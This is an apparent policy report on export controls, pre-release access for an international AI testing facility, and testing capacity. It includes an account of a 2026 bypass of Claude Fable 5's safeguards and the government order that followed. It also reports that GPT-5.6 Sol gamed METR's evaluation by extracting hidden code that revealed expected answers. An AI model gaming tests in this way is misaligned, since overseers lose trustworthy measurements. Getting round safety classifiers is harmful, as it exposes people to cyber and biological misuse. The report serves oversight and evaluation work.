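2. It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
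3. The encryption meets a US federal standard or is at least as effective.
4. Nobody deliberately stores the file in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo.

Under these conditions, a developer could store encrypted weights on a machine in Geneva without exporting them, and the facility's staff could copy the encrypted file without legally receiving the technology. But nobody can test a model while its weights are encrypted. To allow testing, the developer sends the key to a secure enclave in the machine. The processor then decrypts the weights and runs the model in Switzerland, and section 734.18 does not mention enclaves.

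The developer could argue that this still isn't an export. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so the developer has in effect sent the file to itself, and if the enclave works, no foreign person ever sees the weights. The second point is a good argument against a deemed reexport, which requires someone to reveal the technology to a foreign person.

The argument is weaker against an ordinary export, because even sending technology to a company's own office abroad can be an export. The exclusion covers sending, taking and storing technology, but not using it. BIS could reasonably reply that the developer has put a readable copy in Switzerland, even if it exists only inside a chip. The regulations also restrict handing over a key when the sender knows this will release controlled technology without the necessary permission.

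The exclusion therefore probably covers sending the weights to Geneva, but it may not apply once they are decrypted there. A developer would want a written opinion from BIS before relying on the exclusion. The 2025 attacks on enclaves would make a favourable opinion harder to get.

### The exception for nuclear inspectors

A licence exception for AI testers would be more reliable, and the same regulations offer a precedent in their exception for exports to the IAEA and to Euratom, the European nuclear community. It covers items for official use in safeguards, which are inspections that check that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. The agencies can take the items to other countries for inspections as long as they keep control of them. The inspectors who enforce the Chemical Weapons Convention have a similar exception.

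An exception like the IAEA's would suit an AI testing facility because it depends on the organisation and its task, so an exporter doesn't have to apply again whenever the IAEA sends equipment to a different country. BIS could name the facility in a similar exception, limit the use of the weights to testing, and let the facility clear its own staff under agreed rules.

The comparison with nuclear inspection is limited because inspectors mostly need equipment such as cameras and detectors, which they can return or replace, while weights are much easier to copy. BIS would therefore probably want to approve the site, forbid transfers to member states and require proof that the weights were deleted after each test. These terms would also have to cover any fine-tuned copies.

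The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in 2025, restricted the exception that includes the inspectors. For weights going to China and certain other countries, only the section on the US government's own activities was available. This restriction would have affected a branch in Beijing but not a facility in Geneva.

BIS could create an exception for AI testers without a vote in Congress, just as it created several exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule. But it could withdraw the exception in the same way, and it removed most of the Diffusion Rule exceptions in November 2026. The IAEA's position is more secure because its inspections rest on treaties that the United States supports. The facility's position would be stronger if its founding treaty required members to allow exports of weights for testing.

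### Weights from Britain, the EU and China

The facility would also want models from outside the United States. British and EU export law seems unlikely to prevent it from obtaining them. The UK government's *UK Consolidated Strategic Export Control Lists* (2025) include a category for computers, but neither these lists nor the EU's appear to have an entry for general-purpose model weights. However, both Britain and the EU can require a licence for unlisted technology if it might contribute to a weapons programme.

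Electronic transfers count as exports under both American and European law, so Mistral would be exporting its weights if it sent them from Paris to Geneva, though it would probably not need a licence. European law has no general equivalent of the American deemed export, so Mistral could normally let a Chinese tester read its weights in Paris without an export licence.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before exporting any of these technologies.

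China's draft restricts exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Models that are already open are exempt, and those opened in future can get an automatic licence. The facility could therefore keep downloading Chinese open-weight models after release. The developer of a very large model would probably need a Chinese export licence to share the weights with the facility before release.

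API access would be easier because the proposed controls exclude it, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Running a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, a commerce ministry spokesperson said in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. But a company could get an automatic licence if the risk was fairly low, for example if it used its own cloud. A sealed machine that a Chinese developer owned and controlled in Geneva might qualify.

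Hacking tests could raise more export problems. 谢 and 黄 report that the proposals would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding software vulnerabilities. A capable general-purpose model can generate such code and find vulnerabilities, especially without safeguards. Before sending the weights of a version without safeguards abroad, a Chinese developer would want to know whether either entry covers it, whatever the model's size.

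The spokesperson also promised to ease exports for cooperation among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, including work on shared rules. China might therefore treat a facility linked to that organisation more favourably than one set up by the United States and its allies.

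## The June 2026 order on access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department treated API access as an export, even though such access seems to avoid most of these export problems because the weights stay on the developer's computers and a foreign tester receives only answers. The department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone within hours. The order lasted 18 days. Its legal basis was doubtful, but no court ruled on it, and the department kept the option of imposing it again.

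### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

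Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Trump administration about this, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Such letters notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the commerce department sends them fairly regularly, usually to stop shipments of chips or chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, requiring a licence for any export or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including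 Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so American customers lost the models too.

| Date | Event | Customers with Mythos 5 | Customers with Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Trusted Glasswing partners | General public |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence | None | None |
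| 26 June | The department exempts named organisations | Selected US organisations | None |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the requirement | Selected US organisations | General public, from 1 July |

The exemption of 26 June covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. All the organisations were American, according to Chatham House. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had assessed the risk of Mythos 5 reaching the wrong people and that Lutnick considered the safeguards appropriate.

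Four days later Lutnick withdrew the whole requirement in return for three commitments from Anthropic. The company would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity (Spencer Fane, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, 2026). The department reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order, objects that the withdrawal letter sets no criteria for reimposing the requirement and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

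*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's side of the settlement. Anthropic promised the US government expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to assign technical staff to work with the government's evaluators and to provide computing power for their tests. An international testing facility would want almost the same terms.

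### The dispute over the bypass

The government said it feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could get the models and use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller public account by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the bypass, and that it could make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had used export law only after the company refused.

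Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the same bypass as narrow, consisting essentially of asking the model to read a particular set of program files and fix any flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities this way and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic later gave other models the same tasks, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

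Anthropic also argued that the bypass had only got into a safety margin. The company had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A user who gets past the classifiers in one place may therefore get help only with routine defensive work.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's demonstration added little danger by itself, but weaker evidence of how far someone could push the technique. A bypass that works for easy flaws might also work for flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic said this hadn't happened, but it ran the comparison itself and had a financial interest in getting its product back on sale.

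The safeguards may also have had other weaknesses. A member of the House of Lords said on 16 June that AISI had found ways round them before the launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested the models but didn't address that claim, according to Parallel Parliament. Anthropic had said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and that the narrower jailbreaks disclosed to it were harmless or minor. Its description of the narrower jailbreaks is hard to reconcile with the claim made in the Lords, unless AISI's findings were less serious than that claim suggested.

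The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that it got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had not previously heard of any national security threat. But Fortune also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued to senior officials in several calls that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic therefore knew about the complaint, though perhaps not that an export order would follow.

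During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI also thought this of the old safeguards, a worldwide ban was probably excessive. A defender could reply that Anthropic built the new classifier only after receiving the order.

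There was no agreed scale for the severity of jailbreaks at the time. Anthropic has since proposed scoring them on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. Amazon's technique would probably score low on added ability and higher on how easily someone can turn it into an attack. An international facility with access to the model could have done the scoring, with less at stake than either side.

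### Whether an API query is an export

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, which let lawyers examine the two provisions that Lutnick had cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence for specific exports. The grounds are an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence services, or for their purposes, in a set of countries that includes China and Russia.

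For the order to cover someone who only uses an API, the government has to be right about three things:

1. The model is an item that export law covers.
2. Letting a foreigner query the model counts as exporting or releasing it.
3. The risk of diversion justifies a licence requirement for every foreigner.

The first claim is fairly strong for weights, which are a file that someone can copy and use. But Lutnick's letter named the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify any such item.

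The third claim is plausible for people connected to Chinese or Russian intelligence, given what Mythos 5 can do, but much harder to defend for a British civil servant. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

Most of the legal argument is about the second claim. When a tester in Geneva sends a question to a model in California, the weights stay in California and only text travels back. If the tester visits California instead, the government has to show a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS interpreted "release" narrowly in a 2016 rule, under which a release has to reveal the technology and potential access is not enough. Someone using an API never sees the weights, the architecture or the code.

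BIS had reached a similar view of cloud software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS consistently held that remote use is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Companies widely relied on these opinions, which were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. An agency can change its interpretation of the law, but Lutnick did so for one company, in a letter that did not explain why.

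The government's best reply is probably distillation, which means training an imitation on a model's answers. If the imitation can gain much of the model's ability, access to the answers begins to resemble access to the technology. Anthropic itself has often accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way.

Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to ordinary software. A skilled person can, with a lot of work, partly reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the compiled version that computers run. Yet the rule on deemed exports covers source code and expressly excludes object code. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make an API answer a release.

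This comparison is limited because the exclusion applies to releases inside the United States. It helps a foreign tester in California more than one in Geneva. The Geneva tester's lawyers would rely mainly on the fact that the model never left the United States.

Distillation also requires many answers, so the risk of it would be a better reason to limit queries than to ban them entirely. However, a testing facility could easily exceed such a limit, because its normal work would produce enough transcripts for distillation.

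Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an individual answer might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. This avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer even though the model stays where it is. Harvard Law Review replies that the June letter did not mention individual answers, and that answers the model has not yet written amount at most to potential access.

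That reply is effective against the June order but might not protect a facility. Ordinary customers rarely receive such answers because the filters block them. Testers with an unmitigated version would try to obtain these answers, so the theory fits them better than anyone else. The government could also apply the theory to one category of answers without claiming that all API access is an export.

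Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations exempt software that its owner has distributed widely, which might describe Fable 5. A facility couldn't use this defence for an unreleased model.

The order's legal basis was probably weak where it covered people who only used the API. It was stronger for foreign employees of Anthropic who worked directly with the weights.

### The lawsuit and the bill in Congress

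On 23 June the start-up Legion LegalTech sued the government in federal court in Washington. Legion had been building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases, and its developers in Canada had lost access, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. It argued that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. The court did not decide the question, because Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports.

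Rep. Liccardo and three other members of the House of Representatives had raised another objection in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

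No later rule or ruling appears to have settled whether an API query is an export.

Congress could settle the matter with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access alongside exports. Its supporters mostly want to stop Chinese companies from renting chips that they may not buy. But under the House's definition in US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, remote access occurs when four conditions hold:

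1. A foreign person gets access to an item that American export law covers.
2. The access goes through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item is.
4. The commerce secretary has determined that using the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

A British tester in Geneva who queries a model in California would meet the first three conditions if the law covers the model. The secretary could then supply the fourth. A tester in the same building as the model would not have remote access in this sense, so the old question about release would still apply to visits.

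The Senate version is narrower. According to a summary by CongressDocket, it covers cloud infrastructure (rented computing power) and persons "of concern" from countries such as China. It would probably not affect a British tester, and querying a finished model might not count as using infrastructure. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that senators should widen the definition of infrastructure.

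The bill is also some evidence against the legal basis for the June order. FDD Action (2026), which supports the bill, said in June that BIS had no authority to require a licence when foreigners use advanced chips remotely, and the order assumed such a power over models. This evidence isn't conclusive, because Congress sometimes writes a law to confirm a power that an agency may already have. The bill was still pending in the Senate on 25 June, while the order was in force.

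### Whether government testers lost access

AISI had tested both models before their release, so the order did not affect that testing. It is unclear whether AISI lost access afterwards. The order's wording covered AISI's foreign staff, and Anthropic said that it had removed access for all users. The minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide, but she did not say whether this included AISI. AISI was using Mythos 5 by late July, so any interruption was temporary.

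AISI may have been able to continue with an older model, since the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Constantin reported that two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview. AISI had tested a version of that model in May, but it was unclear how Anthropic decided who could keep access.

The American testers were in a better position because the order did not forbid Anthropic from letting American officials use the models. CAISI tested the new classifier, which did not exist until after the order, so CAISI must have worked with the safeguards during the shutdown or immediately after it.

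Foreign governments had to raise the matter with Washington. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Commission negotiated with the White House, and that NATO was among the organisations that lost access. When Britain asked for an exemption, American officials indicated that any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. The restrictions on Fable 5 were later relaxed for everyone.

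### What protection a facility would need

If a similar order arrived on the first day of a 28-day testing window and lasted 18 days, the facility would have ten days left to test. It might get an extension if the order also stopped the developer from releasing the model. But under an arrangement like the one of 26 June, selected American organisations would receive the model while the foreign testers were still waiting.

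The order's doubtful legality wouldn't protect the facility much. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it immediately, since violating export law can bring criminal penalties. Legion took 11 days to file its lawsuit and the government withdrew the order a week later, so a test could easily be over before a court ruled. A developer would also have little reason to fight its own government for foreign testers.

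The quick withdrawal is more encouraging, but the circumstances were unusual. The shutdown took a popular product away from American businesses, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. An order that barred only an international facility would cost the developer almost nothing and inconvenience few American voters. Pressure to withdraw it would come mainly from foreign governments, and Britain's request for an exemption from the June order failed.

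One could object that this reads too much into a single dispute. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies and may have reflected a real security concern. Relations between Anthropic and the administration were also unusually bad. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk earlier in the year, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. A facility that the United States had helped to found might well have received an exemption.

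The letter of 26 June is some evidence for this more hopeful view. Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, before he let anyone use Fable 5. This suggests he cared more about who the users were than how well the filters worked. He also exempted the foreign employees of every organisation on the list, so adding the facility to such a list could cover all its international staff.

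A facility should ask for a standing licence before its first test rather than rely on getting that exemption during a crisis. The licence would have to cover staff of every member nationality, and both queries and answers, including dangerous answers from unmitigated versions. It should also apply to future models automatically, because the June order named particular models and a licence written the same way would soon be out of date.

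A licence would still depend on BIS, which can revoke it. A treaty exemption would be harder to remove, but it would take much longer to negotiate and would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate. Congress could act sooner by adding an exemption for recognised testing bodies to the Remote Access Security Act. If the House version passes without one, the government's power to stop a foreign tester's API access will be much clearer than it was in June.

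A licence or an exemption from export law would not prevent informal pressure. After the order ended, Anthropic no longer needed a licence for Mythos 5, but it continued to coordinate with the government on which foreign partners could have it. In September the White House only had to ask developers to let American officials test new models first, and AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before its release. The facility's agreement with the United States would therefore also have to rule out such requests, or at least limit how long they could delay a test.

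## Release pace and testing time in autumn 2026

A facility with a licence and a cooperative developer still needs time to test a model before its release. Between September and November 2026, five American developers released at least 18 new models. Outside testers whose testing dates are public have mostly had three days to three weeks with a model. By a rough calculation, a facility with three teams would be unable to test nearly half of the models at the autumn's release pace, and a quarter at a much slower pace.

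### Eighteen new models and five variants

*Changelog* (2026), a log of AI releases kept by the company DemandSphere, ends on 8 October. For later releases, the count relies on press reports and the developers' announcements and safety documents, so it may miss some models.

| Developer | New models | Variants |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 (1 September), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Haiku 5.5 (7 October), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 |
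| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (17 November) | GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October), GPT-Rosalind-6 (30 October) |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (2 September), Gemini 4 Argon (30 September), Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen (between Argon and Neon), Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (2 September) |
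| Meta | Muse Spark 1.3 (2 September) | – |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 (21 September) | – |

The Mythos models are the clearest variants, since each is the Fable model of the same number with fewer safeguards. Forlini (2026) reported the second pair in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a specialised model for the life sciences. GPT-6.1 Terra is harder to classify. OpenAI described it in *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a supplement to the safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the two models are closely related. But Terra could also be a smaller model that OpenAI trained separately.

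Only three of the other 18 were clearly new models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were the first of their generations, and Grok 4.7 has a new, larger base model. According to Shao's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, which it had released three weeks earlier. Developers also change models without renaming them. On 7 October, for example, OpenAI published a safety report on updated versions of two models it had launched two weeks before (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, 2026).

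Google released models the fastest in the second half of the period. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) calls Neon the company's "fourth model in just seven weeks", after Argon, Carbon and Hydrogen. On Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon, though it cost about 17 per cent less per task. A facility might reasonably have given Neon a shorter test, but it would have needed access to the model to find out that the gain was small.

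Other developers add to the testing load. DemandSphere lists seven more models from six companies, including DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Mistral, released between 10 September and 6 October. Several came with open weights, so a facility could download them without asking the developer for access, but only after release.

### How long outside testers have had

Outside testers used to get months to test a model before its launch. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 about seven months before launching it in March 2023. Outside testers had snapshots of GPT-4o for roughly ten weeks before its launch in May 2024. By early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI agents, was getting about a week.

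*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects these dates from developers' and testers' reports. An AI model drafted the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries could be wrong. The list leaves out tests whose length nobody published. The last row comes from the tester's own report.

| Model | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
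| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Three weeks, with first access four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | AISI | Less than a week, on an early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI and CAISI | 8 days for AISI, one week for CAISI |
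| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI and CAISI | 3 working days for AISI, one week for CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, on two checkpoints |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | SecureBio | 18 days to the final report, 22 to release |

A short testing window can leave an evaluator without a result. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the launch. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long to develop.

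The test of GPT-6.2 Astra is the best documented of the recent ones. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, got access on 26 October, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI supplied the same model with several sets of safeguards, including a version without the biological filters and an unreleased one that also lacked the model's own biological safeguards.

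SecureBio sent OpenAI its first findings after four days. One of its tests asks an agent to get around the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the filters off, earlier pre-release models had refused every such request, but this one refused only 2.1 per cent. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and with the filters off the new version refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. (Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw mattered mainly for someone who got past the filters or had permission to use the model without them.)

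Four days were therefore enough to find an obvious problem using existing tests, and in the rest of the window OpenAI fixed it and SecureBio checked the fix. This fits Charnock and colleagues' view that testers with three weeks or less can usually find obvious weaknesses but lack the time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. SecureBio had 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that count as appropriate for most tests under the EU's Code of Practice. This was a clear improvement on the eight calendar days SecureBio had with GPT-5.5 in April, but one test can't show that windows in general are getting longer.

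The depth of testers' access seems to have changed less than its length. For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR (2026) got the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, all through an API. That is good level 1 access in the scheme Charnock and colleagues proposed. It doesn't include fine-tuning or activations, which take longer to use well, so a facility that wanted them would also need a longer testing window.

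### How many teams a facility would need

AISI's record is the best guide to how many models a government body can test. By the commonly cited figure, it tested about 30 models from 2023 to 2025, or roughly 15 a year once it was running. It isn't clear how many were unreleased when tested. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three models and gives no newer total. At 15 models a year, AISI would need more than a year to test the autumn's 18 new models, though it has probably become faster.

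Agner Krarup Erlang's formula gives the share of telephone calls that fail because every line is busy. It also gives a first estimate of the share of models that a facility would miss. The estimate assumes that each team tests one model at a time, models arrive at random, and a developer releases its model untested if every team is busy.

Suppose that developers submit 40 models a year and that each test takes three weeks. Both numbers are illustrative. The average number of models that would be under test at once, if there were always a free team, is

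a = 40 × 3 / 52 ≈ 2.31

With c teams, the share of models missed is

B = (a^c / c!) / Σ (a^k / k!), summing over k from 0 to c

For three teams this comes to about 2.05 / 8.02, or 26 per cent. The figure is high, even though three teams are more than the average of 2.3, because four or five models arrive close together in some weeks and teams can't save up spare time from quiet weeks.

| Teams | 40 models a year, 3 weeks each | 40 models a year, 5 weeks each | 72 models a year, 3 weeks each |
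|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 44% | 46% |
| 4 | 13% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 | 6% | 19% | 21% |
| 7 | 1% | 6% | 7% |

The last column extends the autumn's pace of 18 new models in three months to a whole year. Autumn may have been unusually busy, but the count also leaves out variants, unnamed updates and every developer outside the five.

The true figures would be worse than the formula gives, because releases cluster rather than arriving at random. Developers respond to each other, and they often launch several sizes of a model together. Four of the five developers released a new model in the first three days of September. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day, one day after Grok 4.7 came out.

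If each model had been tested for the three weeks immediately before its release, eight tests would have been under way at once between 16 and 21 September: Grok 4.7, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Argon and Haiku 5.5. The average number of simultaneous tests at that release pace is about four. A facility with three teams could have tested at most three of the eight models before release, and one with five teams would still have missed three.

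A facility could limit the harm from missed models by choosing which ones to skip, though the formula counts them all equally. If developers told it their release dates in advance, it could leave a minor model untested to keep a team free for the first Gemini 4. But developers guard their release dates closely, and a rival's launch can change them.

### Delays that a multinational body adds

SecureBio could start work on the day it received access. An international facility might first need an export licence, and the American government's own review might come before that. If the facility tested on its own machines or in an enclave, engineers would have to install and check the weights. New testers might wait months for security clearance, as new testers did at the Huawei centre, so the facility couldn't hire extra people for a busy month.

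The report would take time too. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's public summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol test. SecureBio published its summary of the GPT-6.2 Astra test 19 days after giving OpenAI the final report. METR and SecureBio are small organisations without member governments. The members of an international facility would also have to agree on what the results mean, and a country with its own AI companies might want softer wording.

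If installing a model took one week and agreeing the report took another, a three-week test would occupy a team for five weeks. These durations are invented, but under them three teams would miss 44 per cent of the models. A facility with the 22 days that SecureBio had before release would have only eight left for testing after these two weeks.

The facility could avoid much of this delay by preparing in advance. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that adding another assessor to the American framework would take time and resources, but considers this manageable because the research centres it proposes already have government contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The facility could similarly get a standing licence, keep a reserve of cleared testers and install its machines before it needed them. It could also let its technical director issue findings immediately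 and have member governments add their comments later. Some governments would probably dislike that because they would lose the chance to block a report.

### Starting earlier and testing less

Standing access to checkpoints would let the facility begin testing a model before the developer considers it finished. METR has already done this on a small scale with GPT-5. It received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release.

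Standing access costs the developer staff time, and accounts that stay open for months are easier for a thief to exploit. The facility would also spend time on models that never come out. DemandSphere mentions a report that OpenAI cancelled a planned GPT-6.1 Astra after concerns in internal testing. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but if it is true, outsiders who had spent three weeks on that model would have had no release to advise on. (They might have helped OpenAI to reach the same decision.)

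SecureBio's results fit the expectation that findings about ability stay valid longer than findings about safeguards. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model. All scored about 59 to 62 per cent on a set of virology questions, but their refusals in the DNA-order test ranged from none to all. So when a developer changes only the safeguards, the facility can keep its results on ability and repeat only the safeguard tests.

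A facility could give every model a one-week check and reserve the full three weeks for those that had changed a lot. If half of 40 models needed only the short check, the average test would take two weeks, and three teams would miss about 14 per cent of models instead of 26 per cent. OpenAI already works somewhat like this. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models in one document, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) concentrates on biology and chemistry, where a life-sciences model is most likely to have changed.

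The short check could miss something, especially if the facility uses version numbers to decide which models to test fully. DemandSphere records that the score on a test of scientific work by AI agents rose from 24.7 per cent for Fable 5 to 52.6 per cent for Fable 5.1, although the version number suggests a minor update. Several small updates in a row can also add up to a large change without any one of them triggering a full test. The facility should therefore use its own first results to decide whether to run a full test, and compare each model with the last one it tested fully.

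### Automated tests

Automated tests can run on every new model within days, and in principle on several models at once. SecureBio produced its result in four days partly because the benchmarks were ready before the model arrived. Computing time is also easier to buy at short notice than experts' time.

But somebody still has to interpret the results. METR's main test estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an estimate of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range where METR trusts its test. An automated system could have reported either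 number, and the two support very different decisions.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI expected its hardest hacking test, a simulated company network, to last "for a lot longer", but GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it within five hours (Shanklin, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*). METR has a similar problem with AI research. The full title of its November assessment of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". A facility that automated most of its testing would save on each test but need a permanent team to write new ones, drawn from the same small pool of people as its testers.

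### Sharing the work among institutes

Suppose two national institutes have three teams each, and both try to test the same 40 models. Each misses 26 per cent. If they instead pool their six teams and assign each model to just one team, they miss about 2 per cent, according to the formula. No other remedy reduces the share of missed models as much without extra staff.

If members divided up the models, nobody would repeat the tests, so an error like Singapore's first maths score in the 2024 pilot could go unnoticed. Members would also have to accept each other's results, sometimes from tests they weren't allowed to see. A sensible compromise would be to have two teams test each of the models most likely to be dangerous and divide up the rest.

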